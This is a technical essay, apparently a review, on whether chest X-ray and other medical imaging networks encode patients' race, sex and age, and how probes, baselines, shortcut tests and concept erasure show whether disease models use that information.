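In the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, Ipek Oruc, who led the work, takes the gap between 66 and 100 per cent as a sign that there are more differences to discover. Researchers have already named some differences. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work on young adults that combined known clinical measurements, such as vessel angles, optic disc shape and the colour around the disc, and reached an AUROC of 0.78. Delavari and colleagues object that this work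 tested about 40 measurements on one set of images without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be flukes.

If we take 0.78 at face value, the named measurements provide a squared separation d² of about 1.2, compared with 7.1 for the network that scored 0.97. That is about a sixth of the network's d², ignoring differences between the two groups of patients. The trained readers' 66 per cent corresponds to about a twentieth. So some of what was called "invisible" had only gone unnoticed, but even after a deliberate search, most of the information the best network uses has not been identified.

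Race in X-rays may be a harder case. The network could still predict race from filtered images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays, which suggests that some of the signal is invisible to people. Sutariya and Petersen also cite a study that predicted race from a count of how often each shade of grey occurs in the image, with all anatomy discarded. Nobody can make that count by eye, although a computer could plot it as a chart that a person could read.

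### Cues in plain sight

Clinicians can also see a cue without connecting it with race, such as the direction of the beam in a chest X-ray. The beam usually passes from back to front when the patient is standing, but usually from front to back when the patient is too ill to leave bed, which makes the heart look larger. A radiologist recognises the difference at once. If one racial group has X-rays in bed more often, the direction carries information about race, but a radiologist who sees it would have no reason to think so.

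A 2024 study by W. Lotter in *Nature Communications* found that technical settings such as the view contribute substantially to a network's ability to detect race. Sutariya and Petersen cite this finding as their reason for dropping side views from their own experiments.

Even so, a cue with only two values can't explain the network's performance by itself. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group's X-rays and 40 per cent of another's come from bedside machines, which is an invented but large difference. Knowing the view would then give an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference, or 0.60. To reach 0.97 from the view alone, the shares would have to be something like 97 and 3 per cent. The view may still help a network when combined with other cues, for example by making differences in heart size easier to interpret.

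Gichoya and colleagues state in their summary that the detection of race is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates". Besides the tests on body size and disease, they trained classifiers on images from a single machine and from a single hospital site, and performance held up. On digitised copies of the Stanford X-rays, performance fell but stayed above chance. They also argue that all patients in the Boston and Stanford collections went through the same process at the same location, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's result makes this assumption hard to accept, since two patients at the same hospital can be X-rayed in different positions. Using one machine removes some of this variation, but a technician still chooses the exposure and how tightly to frame the chest.

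In heart ultrasound, known differences between groups account for much more of a model's ability to predict race. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on ultrasound videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. On new Stanford patients, the Stanford network predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93, but race with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74. At Cedars-Sinai, a list of patients' other illnesses alone separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, while the network trained there reached 0.59 from the standard view of the heart. High blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure were all more common among the Black patients, and several of these conditions change how the heart looks.

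The team then selected patients so that race and sex went together to a chosen degree. At a setting of 80 per cent, 80 per cent of White patients were men and 80 per cent of the rest were women. Consider a network that detects only sex, with an AUROC of 0.84. If we draw one White and one non-White patient at random from such a sample, the chance that they are a man and a woman respectively is 0.64, the chance of the reverse is 0.04, and the chance that they are of the same sex is 0.32. The network's AUROC for race is then

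0.64 × 0.84 + 0.04 × 0.16 + 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 0.70,

although it has learned nothing about race. As the researchers varied the mixture of sexes or ages, the actual AUROC for race moved between 0.53 and 0.85. Sex and age scores hardly changed when they varied the mixture of races.

The test patients behind the figure of 0.85 must have had the same skew as the training patients, because a network that had learned sex instead of race would do no better than guessing on patients whose sex was unrelated to their race. The experiment shows that a network will use sex as a shortcut when sex and race are correlated, but in the real data the correlation was small. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5 per cent of White patients and 54.1 per cent of Black patients were men. A network that identified sex perfectly and used nothing else to predict race would reach an AUROC of only 0.52. Matching the groups by sex lowered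 the network's score for White patients from 0.59 to 0.57, so if confounders explain the rest, there must be several of them.

As with the Michigan X-rays, the low scores don't show the most that a network could detect. On Cedars-Sinai patients, the network from Stanford scored between 0.63 and 0.71 for the three racial groups, while the network trained at Cedars-Sinai, using the same view of the heart, scored between 0.54 and 0.60. For Asian patients, the Stanford network scored 0.66 and the local one 0.54. The local videos evidently contained more information about race than the local network detected, perhaps because it was trained on far fewer patients, though on more videos.

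Results for heart ultrasound and chest X-rays may differ because an ultrasound video shows little except the heart, while a chest X-ray takes in the whole upper body. A 2025 study of heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, found that networks could tell Black from White people very accurately from a single image, and that they relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and on image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the picture and fell when they cropped the picture tightly around it.

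Anyone can see a layer of fat, but Delavari and colleagues point out that heat maps only give a location. A map that highlights the fat does not show whether the network relies on its thickness, its brightness or something else about it. For chest X-rays, it remains unproven that ordinary cues explain most of the signal, because the recorded differences between patients predict race far less well than the images do. Gichoya and colleagues are right that nobody has found the explanation, but their summary goes further than this by ruling out proxies.

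### What a clinician's silence is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks it 80 per cent likely that a disease network encodes race. She asks clinicians to review its images and outputs, and they notice nothing. Assume that they would never raise a false alarm and would notice a real encoding 10 per cent of the time, a figure that none of these studies measured.

Out of 100 such networks, 80 encode race, and the clinicians catch 8 of these. The other 92 pass, and 72 of them, or 78 per cent, encode race. When a network passes the review, the auditor's estimate of the probability that it encodes race therefore falls from 80 per cent to 78.

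More generally, if clinicians notice a real encoding with probability d and never raise a false alarm, then when they report none, the odds that one exists are multiplied by 1 − d. Here d is 0.1, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 3.6:1. To lower the probability of an encoding from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, clinicians would have to catch 75 per cent of real encodings. To lower it to 5 per cent, they would have to catch nearly 99 per cent.

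For race, even 10 per cent may be too high. A reviewer who works from images and outputs alone has to judge each patient's race from the image, and then notice over many patients that the network treats the groups differently. The three radiologists in the study by Yang and colleagues could barely judge race from the images. They could judge sex, so a clinician's failure to notice anything about sex should count for more than a failure to notice anything about race. If false alarms are rare, one clinician who points to a specific cue is stronger evidence than a whole panel that sees nothing.

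Asking more clinicians helps less than it seems to, because they share the same training and the same eyesight. If none of them knows what to look for, the hundredth adds almost nothing to the first. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing something, three clinicians who noticed nothing would lower the probability that there was anything to notice to 74 per cent, and 100 would lower it to about 1 in 9,400. Radiologists had looked at chest X-rays for generations without noticing race in them. If their failures had been independent, that record would have been overwhelming evidence that there was nothing to see.

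## Probing models trained to detect disease

The most accurate race classifiers were trained on X-rays labelled with race. Hospital software is usually trained on disease labels, and a network trained that way could in principle discard any information it doesn't need to predict those labels.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether networks trained for other tasks encode race. They trained one network to detect disease in the Boston X-rays and another to recognise individual patients in them, without giving either one race labels. They then froze both networks and trained a linear probe on each to predict race from the numbers the network passed to its final layer.

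The probe's AUROC on the disease network was 0.86 for Black, 0.84 for White and 0.80 for Asian patients. It was 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90 on the patient-recognition network. A network trained directly to predict race from the same collection scored 0.97 or 0.98. The patient-recognition result is not very surprising, because a person's recorded race is the same on every X-ray. Features that correlate with race therefore help to tell people apart, but they are not obviously needed to detect disease.

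The team concluded that disease models are likely to learn unintended cues about race "and incorporate these cues in their decision making". They did not test whether the cues affected decisions. It is also unclear whether the network learned the cues, because the team did not run the same probe on a network that had never trained on X-rays and so could not tell how much of the 0.86 was due to disease training.

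### Probing networks that never saw an X-ray

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the published version of their preprint. They used 127,118 scans from Stanford (CheXpert) and 183,207 from Boston (MIMIC-CXR), and no patient's scans appeared in both the training and test data. They call this kind of probe, which replaces a network's prediction layer, the "supervised prediction layer information test".

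They applied it to four versions of the same network design. One had random weights and no training at all. Another had learned only to classify the everyday photographs in ImageNet. The other two had learned to detect disease, one from all patients and one from White patients only. These are the AUROCs for identifying Black patients, with a network trained to predict race for comparison:

| Network | Stanford | Boston |
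|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Race | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A probe on the untrained network does better than guessing because the network's 1,024 numbers are arbitrary combinations of the pixels. If two groups of patients differ in how much of the frame the body fills, for example, some of those combinations will differ too, and a probe can detect the difference.

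The photograph network had never been trained on medical images, yet on the Stanford data the probe did as well on it as on the disease network. In their preprint, Glocker and colleagues report that they started disease training from the photograph network's weights, so the table shows the same network before and after that training. At Stanford, disease training left the score for Black patients unchanged. In Boston, it raised the scores for Black and White patients by 0.03 and lowered the score for Asian patients by 0.02. Nearly all of the 0.81 was available before the network was trained on any X-rays, so that score alone doesn't show that the network learned to recognise race while learning to recognise disease.

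The network trained only on White patients is a different kind of control, because race did not vary in its training data and recognising it could not have helped the network fit the disease labels. The probe still reached 0.79 and 0.80. Belinkov describes a similar experiment on language models, in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy gave every training example the same value of some linguistic property and found that a probe could still learn to predict the property. So a probe can succeed even if the attribute was not useful to the model in training.

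Baselines help establish where a model's information about race came from, but a prediction layer built on top could use that information whatever its origin. Even the network trained on photographs encodes race when given X-rays. This high baseline should concern an auditor looking for hidden encodings, because it suggests that ordinary image networks will carry information about race unless something removes it.

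The untrained network can also help interpret a failed probe. If a probe scores 0.5 on a disease network, the auditor can run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. If it scores 0.67 there, the probe works, and training has made race harder for the probe to detect. If it scores 0.5 there too, the probe or its training data may be at fault.

The untrained network needs the same design as the disease network because the baseline varies with the design. With ResNet-34, another common design, the untrained network scored 0.58 for Black patients at Stanford, the photograph network 0.73 and the disease network 0.76. For sex among White patients at Stanford, the untrained network scored 0.86 with the first design and 0.68 with ResNet-34.

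In all these tests, the probe did much worse than a network trained to predict race. By the same bell-curve arithmetic as before, an AUROC of 0.78 for the probe and 0.97 for the race network means the probe recovered about a sixth of the d² that the race network found in the same images. The disease network may have discarded the rest, or its last layer may hold some of it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

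### Colours and shapes

Glocker and colleagues use an imagined set of points to explain why a successful probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Each point is either blue or orange, and either a cross or a circle. A network learns to predict the colour from two features, x₁ and x₂, and a probe then tries to predict the shape.

In scenario A, x₁ alone determines colour and x₂ alone determines shape. A network trained on colour needs only x₁. If it keeps nothing else, the shape probe fails, and shape can't have influenced the colour predictions.

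In scenario B, colour and shape both depend on both features, but in different ways. Suppose points are blue when x₁ + x₂ = 1 and orange when the sum is −1, and crosses when x₁ − x₂ = 1 and circles when the difference is −1. The blue cross lies at (1, 0) and the blue circle at (0, 1). The colour layer computes x₁ + x₂, so its output is the same for both points and does not depend on shape. A probe that computes x₁ − x₂ still predicts shape perfectly, because the network had to keep both features to predict colour.

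In scenario C, blue points are crosses and orange points are circles, so one boundary separates both the colours and the shapes. Whatever the network uses to predict colour also predicts shape.

The probe fails in scenario A and succeeds in both B and C. If colour stands for disease and shape for race, a network in scenario B may be safe, while Glocker and colleagues advise against using one in scenario C. The probe score is perfect in both, so it cannot distinguish B from C. Real data would fall between these cases, with race and disease correlated to some degree.

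### Resampling, joint training and pictures of the features

The researchers looked for other evidence to distinguish B from C. They first had to account for differences between the patients, which can cause a gap by themselves. At Stanford, 33 per cent of Black patients' scans showed pleural effusion, compared with 41 per cent of White patients' scans, and the Black patients were several years younger on average. The researchers therefore drew scans from the test set, with repeats allowed, so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rate.

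With the cut-off for "no finding" set so that the Stanford network wrongly cleared 20 per cent of all scans with disease, it wrongly cleared 23 per cent of those from Black patients. On the resampled test set, the figure was 20 per cent for every racial group, so the mix of patients seems to explain that gap. It did not explain the gap for effusion, because after resampling the network still detected 72 per cent of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78 per cent in White patients.

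Next they trained a single network to predict disease, sex and race together, using three prediction layers on one shared representation. If knowing a patient's race helps to detect disease, training the network to predict race might improve its disease predictions, but it did not. At Stanford, the AUROCs for "no finding" and for effusion both fell from 0.87 to 0.86. One could object that the ordinary disease network already had all the race information it needed. Glocker and colleagues reply that a probe should then predict race from the ordinary network about as well as the joint network does, but the probe's AUROC was 0.78, about 0.17 lower. But a network can use even weak information about race, and 0.78 is well above chance.

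Finally, they examined the representation itself using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They plotted 3,000 patients along the first four directions and coloured the points by disease, sex, race or age. In the disease network, the first direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, and younger patients tended to lie with the healthy. The plots showed no obvious pattern for race or sex. In the jointly trained network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Since the directions are at right angles to one another, this looks like scenario B.

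Inspecting plots can miss an encoding. The plots of the disease network show no sign of race, but a linear probe can predict race from the same 1,024 numbers with an AUROC of 0.78. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the points vary along them, and information about race may lie in directions with little variation.

Statistical tests showed differences that were not visible to the eye. Asian and Black patients differed slightly along the main disease direction, and Black patients differed from both other groups in the network's raw score for effusion. Glocker and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that the networks use race, but that they may have missed weak links. That seems right, and it is a weaker conclusion than saying that the networks ignore race.

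### A foundation model against a conventional network

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), the same group used these methods to compare a chest X-ray foundation model by Sellergren and others with the group's own disease network from Stanford. The foundation model had learned first from everyday photographs and then from more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. In the second stage, it learned to tell normal images from abnormal ones. Its developers let outsiders submit an image and receive its representation, but they have not released the weights, so outside auditors can't probe the earlier layers.

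The researchers took the first three directions of variation in each model, which mainly capture disease. Along each one, they compared men with women and each pair of racial groups, for 12 comparisons per model. Ten of these differences were statistically significant in the foundation model and four in the conventional network. The result held when they kept only one scan per patient. They concluded that the foundation model encodes sex and race more strongly.

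This is weaker evidence than probe scores would have been. With enough scans, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, so the number of significant tests is a poor measure of how large the differences are. The three directions also account for only 37 per cent of the variation in the foundation model's representation, compared with 53 per cent in the conventional network's, and the tests ignore the rest. The paper does support the more specific claim that sex and race overlap more with the main disease directions in the foundation model than in the conventional network.

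Classifiers built on the foundation model also performed worse than the conventional network, and their performance varied more between patient groups. The team scored them by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For effusion, each classifier scored about 11 per cent lower on Black patients than its average over all groups. But the conventional network had the advantage of having trained on X-rays from the same Stanford collection, and all of its layers had adapted to the task, while the foundation model stayed frozen. The study covers only one foundation model, so it can't show that such models are worse in general.

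### Controls for a positive result

*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the usual view that a probe's accuracy means something only relative to a stated control. One such control is an untrained network, and researchers in other fields have also found that probes do well on these. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network for designing molecules. On 32,054 molecules, a probe predicted how drug-like each one was with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained copy. For molecular size and weight, the untrained copy did slightly better. The researchers did not count high probe scores as evidence that the network had learned any chemistry. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applies the same idea to brain MRI. It compares three networks of the same design: one trained on about 41,000 brain scans, one trained on CT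 scans and one untrained. Its main finding is that a probe can identify the site of a scan from the untrained network.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one cannot rule out that the probe itself did the learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the list of numbers that the language model ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one each time the word appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and remembering its label.

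A linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, where the labels are arbitrary. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The MLP's result on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the MLP does almost as well with arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

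Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words were easier to recognise there.

Belinkov finds it unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. For X-rays, one natural choice is to use patients in place of words, giving each patient a random label shared by all of that patient's images. A probe could do well on these labels only by recognising patients whose images were in its training data. Dividing the data by patient, as Glocker and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did, prevents this, and a researcher can use the random labels to check that the division was done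 properly.

A simpler version shuffles the labels without keeping them consistent. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes probes on models that process both images and text. The probes identified whether a model was working with or without an image with at least 99 per cent accuracy. When the researchers assigned labels at random, accuracy averaged 48 or 49 per cent and never exceeded 53 per cent in any layer, so the probes were not finding patterns in noise.

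Shuffling the race labels does not rule out confounding. If Black patients in a collection are younger than the other patients, a probe can predict race partly from age. Shuffling also breaks the link between race and age, so the probe's score on shuffled labels drops to chance and its real score looks sound. Researchers have to match or resample the patients to detect this problem.

These controls protect against false positives, but some make false negatives more likely. A small probe can't memorise much, but it may also miss a complicated encoding. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues instead recommend using the most complex probe available to get the best estimate of what a representation contains. An auditor who wants to show that a model does not encode race should follow their advice.

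### Current foundation models

Askari and Golnari measured how strongly three widely used foundation models encode age, race and sex in X-rays from 15,000 Stanford patients. BiomedCLIP learned from scientific images paired with text, DINOv2 from general images and RAD-DINO from radiology images. The researchers averaged each patient's representations and trained linear probes on the averages. The AUROCs, averaged over the categories of each attribute, were:

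| Model | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

DINOv2 is the control here, as the photograph network was for Glocker and colleagues, and the result is similar. RAD-DINO, the radiology model, encodes race only slightly more strongly than DINOv2 does. Its training images included the Stanford collection, which may inflate that lead, and Askari and Golnari treat its scores as an upper bound. BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images, encodes all three attributes less strongly than DINOv2. The effect of medical training on how much a model encodes about patients evidently varies.

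Kim and colleagues found similar results in Boston. They probed six frozen models, four of them trained only on everyday images, and could tell Black from White patients with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90, averaging 0.83. These figures are not directly comparable with Askari and Golnari's, which average over more than two racial groups.

The scores also depend on how researchers train the probe. When Askari and Golnari trained a second set of linear probes with different settings, the score for race rose from 0.68 to 0.70 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.78 to 0.80 on RAD-DINO. This change is as large as RAD-DINO's lead over DINOv2. They also trained MLP probes. On BiomedCLIP, the MLP scored 0.82 for age and the linear probe scored 0.75, so the linear probe had missed some of the information. For race, the MLP scored 0.68, below the linear probe's 0.70.

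An MLP can imitate a linear probe almost exactly, so its lower score must come from how it was fitted to the data rather than from what it can express. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* uses the rule that a linear probe's score is not an underestimate if a small neural network does no better. The MLP's lower score casts doubt on this rule, because the small network may have learned badly.

For some models, a probe can find no sign of race even though the representations encode it. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares three kinds of probe on models that learned from images paired with text. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patient the most common label among the patients with the most similar representations, predicted race little better than guessing on almost all the models. Linear probes also failed on some of them, but an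 MLP probe could still predict race.

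## Does the model use what it encodes?

A probe can find race equally well in a disease model that relies on it and in one that does not, as Glocker and colleagues illustrate with crosses and circles. To tell the two apart, researchers compare the predictions of models that encode an attribute to different degrees, or remove the attribute from one model and see how its predictions change.

### Turning the encoding up and down

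Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, took the first approach. They call an attribute's influence a shortcut if it affects a model's fairness without considerably improving its accuracy. This definition allows for legitimate uses of an attribute. Age, for example, raises the risk of many diseases, so a model may be right to use it.

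The researchers trained networks to predict disease and age from the same representation, with a separate output for each. During training, each output sends corrections back to the shared layers, and the researchers multiplied the corrections from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the representation more informative about age, a factor of zero gives an ordinary disease model, and a negative factor reverses the corrections so that the network loses information about age. They trained five models at each of 25 factors, 125 in total, to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A linear predictor trained on an ordinary model's frozen representation estimated age with an average error of about 12 years, compared with 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age and 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

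For each model, the team also measured how steeply its error rates changed with the patient's age. If age encoding makes models unfair, the two measures should rise together across the 125 models. They repeated the test after discarding some training images to widen or remove the age difference between patients with and without effusion. They also applied it to acne in a skin-disease model and to race in X-rays from Stanford. A positive correlation in this table means that models with a stronger encoding were less fair:

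| Condition | Attribute | Age difference between patients with and without it | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | close to 0 | −0.12 |
| Effusion, original data | Age | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Acne | Age | 18.6 years | 0.18 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | not applicable | 0.47 |

The test worked as it should for effusion. The more closely age and disease were associated in the training data, the more the models' fairness depended on age encoding. Among models that all encoded age about equally well, with an average error of around nine years, performance changed by 1.6 per cent per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47 per cent per decade in those trained on biased data. An auditor using a probe for age would have given both groups about the same score.

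Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut probably doesn't explain the acne model's lower sensitivity in older patients, but their evidence is thin. The acne correlation of 0.18 is only slightly smaller than the 0.22 they accept as a sign of a shortcut for effusion, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The acne result missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but each data point is a trained model, and the same correlation across twice as many models would have been significant. I think both effects are weak.

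The race result is stronger. Some of the 123 models for enlarged hearts were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, and models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair. This still doesn't prove that the ordinary model used race itself, because reversing the corrections removes whatever helps to predict race, which may include body shape or signs of other illnesses.

### Thousands of models and new hospitals

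Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They compared how often the models wrongly labeled patients in each group "no finding" or missed one of the three diseases tested. The gap between the youngest adults and patients over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

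Yang and colleagues found that, within a task, models that encoded an attribute more strongly also had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in "no finding", 0.71 for race in effusion, and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They compared models trained for the same task on data from the same hospital, and Brown and colleagues also found a correlation in most comparisons of that kind. Brown and colleagues describe encoding as a poor guide to fairness, which it was when they compared models trained on different data. An auditor usually has a probe score for one model and no similar models to compare it with, so the correlation is of little help to her.

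The Boston correlations are also weaker evidence of use than they look. Brown and colleagues set the strength of the encoding directly, while Yang and colleagues mostly let it vary with training settings such as the learning rate. A setting that makes a network learn more from its images could strengthen its encoding of race and, separately, widen the gap.

The team then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were accurate in Boston were usually accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 pairs of task and attribute had a negative correlation, and three more had only a weak positive one.

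A hospital that buys a model can't choose it by its fairness on data the developer has never seen, so Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model using only Boston data. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. On average, choosing the model with the weakest encoding of the attribute gave smaller fairness gaps at the new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The best of the training methods was an adversarial one, in which a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the representation and the disease network is trained to make that prediction fail.

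This is the best argument for treating a strong encoding as a warning sign even when a model looks fair, but it provides little evidence about race in particular. Only one of the outside collections, from Stanford, records race. On my count, race alone accounts for four of the 42 combinations, and race together with sex for another four. The published p-value for the comparison is below 10⁻⁹³, smaller than the test could produce from two sets of 42 results. It was probably calculated from the 1,000 random resamples of those results. If so, every extra resample would shrink it further, so it doesn't measure the strength of the evidence.

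### Taking the attribute out

A more direct test is to remove the attribute from a representation and measure how much worse the disease classifier performs. Kim and colleagues did this for 24 patient attributes, 10 findings and six frozen foundation models, for a total of 1,440 tests. For an attribute with two values, such as Black or White, they calculated each group's average representation and subtracted it from the representation of every member of that group. For age, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear function of age could predict. They then trained a new linear disease classifier on what remained and recorded the loss in AUROC.

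The losses bore little relation to how well a probe could detect the attribute. The last column gives the average strength of the statistical link between the attribute and the 10 findings, as the absolute logarithm of the odds ratio, where 0 means no link:

| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Loss in disease AUROC | Link with findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.35 |
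| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 | 0.24 |
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 | 0.09 |

The link with the findings accounted for half of the variation in the losses, and adding the strength of the encoding accounted for less than one percentage point more. This makes sense because signs of heart failure are useful for detecting fluid in the lungs, which heart failure causes. But the link doesn't predict the loss for race. Age has about the same average link with the findings as race (0.23), yet removing age caused a loss of 0.012, eight times the loss from removing race. Kim and colleagues explain that race is linked to only a few of the findings, and mostly through other illnesses.

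Kim and colleagues also measured the race gap, the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among four racial groups. It averaged 0.069 over nine models. In the six models on which they tested removal, removing race information changed the gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing information about heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, as did removing all three. They conclude that the gap does not come from race information that a linear method could remove.

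The result for race was close to unavoidable, however. Everyone in a racial group loses the same vector m, so a linear classifier with weights w gives each of them a new score of

w·(x − m) = w·x − w·m,

which is the old score minus a constant. The constant differs between groups, but within a group the patients stay in the same order, so the group's AUROC can't change. Any change has to come from retraining the classifier. The method could therefore hardly have narrowed an AUROC gap, whatever had caused it.

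There may also have been little gap to narrow. Subtracting the lowest of four estimates from the highest gives a positive number even if the groups are equal, because each estimate contains some error. In Lotfinia and colleagues' analysis of X-rays from the same Boston hospital, the typical race gap in AUROC across 117 models was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced 0.046. None of the 117 gaps was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues report that the confidence interval for their gap excludes zero, but a highest-minus-lowest difference can never be negative, so this is no evidence of a real gap. They also note that average AUROC was almost equal across the groups, between 0.752 and 0.767.

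The small loss for race is more informative, but it does not show that race has no effect on the predictions, because AUROC barely changes when a whole group's scores move up or down. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves in sick and healthy patients, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.80. A fifth of the patients are Black, as in this study, and disease is equally common in both groups. If every Black patient's score rises by 0.3 standard deviations, pairs of sick and healthy patients from the same group keep their order. Pairs from different groups are 32 per cent of the total, and the share in the right order falls from 80.0 to 79.5 per cent. The overall AUROC drops by less than 0.002, about the size of the loss that Kim and colleagues measured. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 20 per cent of healthy White patients, the classifier wrongly flags 29 per cent of healthy Black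 patients.

Retraining can also hide the original classifier's reliance on race, because the new classifier may get the same help from another feature and lose little performance. The experiment measures whether the classifier can do without the linear race signal, which doesn't establish whether the original classifier used it.

### An erasure that did narrow a gap

Askari and Golnari removed age, race and sex together from the representations of Stanford X-rays, and some gaps shrank considerably. They used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which alters a representation so that no linear classifier can recover the chosen attributes from the data used to fit it. On the altered representations they trained MLP disease classifiers with 512 hidden units. Their main measure was underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier gives "no finding" to patients whose X-rays do show disease. These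 are the gaps before and after erasure, with the largest group as the reference:

| Comparison | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| Aged 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black and White | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

Erasing age from BiomedCLIP's encodings reduced the gap for patients under 40 by 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 15) and lowered AUROC by about 0.02. The gap probably shrank because young patients are less often ill, so a classifier that can detect age tends to call them healthy even when they are not, and removing age would remove that tendency. Before erasure, the classifier missed disease slightly less often in patients over 80 than in the reference group, and afterwards it missed disease slightly more often in them.

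The result for race is inconclusive. The gap on BiomedCLIP halved, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With only three training runs, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, so a real reduction of five points could easily go undetected.

The two studies mostly agree on individual attributes, even though erasure narrowed the gaps in only one of them. Age was among the three attributes that mattered most in Boston and was the one whose erasure clearly helped at Stanford. Neither study found a clear change for race.

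The choice of metric probably explains much of the remaining difference. Underdiagnosis depends on where a group's scores lie relative to a threshold, and erasure can shift those scores. Kim and colleagues tested how removal affected AUROC gaps, which do not measure such shifts. At a fixed threshold, they found much larger false-positive gaps between age and racial groups, of 14 to 17 percentage points, but they do not report how removal affected these. LEACE also applies the same formula to every image, so it can reorder patients within a group, which subtracting a group average cannot do.

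The type of classifier also matters, because an MLP can use nonlinear traces of an attribute that linear erasure leaves behind. Erasure might therefore help MLP classifiers less than linear ones. The smaller improvement on RAD-DINO fits this, because more of the age information survived erasure in that model. The studies also used data from different hospitals and handled labels differently. Askari and Golnari treated a disease as absent if the report did not mention it, while Kim and colleagues left such cases out. To find out which of these differences matters, someone would have to erase one attribute at a time from the same models and report both kinds of gap for linear and MLP classifiers.

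### One threshold for everyone

Lotfinia and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that race gaps lie in where the scores fall relative to the threshold. Each of their 117 chest X-ray models was a linear classifier on a frozen public model, with a single threshold set to catch 80 per cent of disease cases in the validation images. Within Boston and within Stanford, no model had a significant race gap in AUROC. But in Boston, 107 of the 117 had a significant race gap in false positives, typically 12 more per 100 healthy X-rays in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At Stanford, 54 models had a significant gap, typically six per 100.

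The team had to test each hospital separately. When they pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, apparently because racial groups are unevenly spread across the hospitals.

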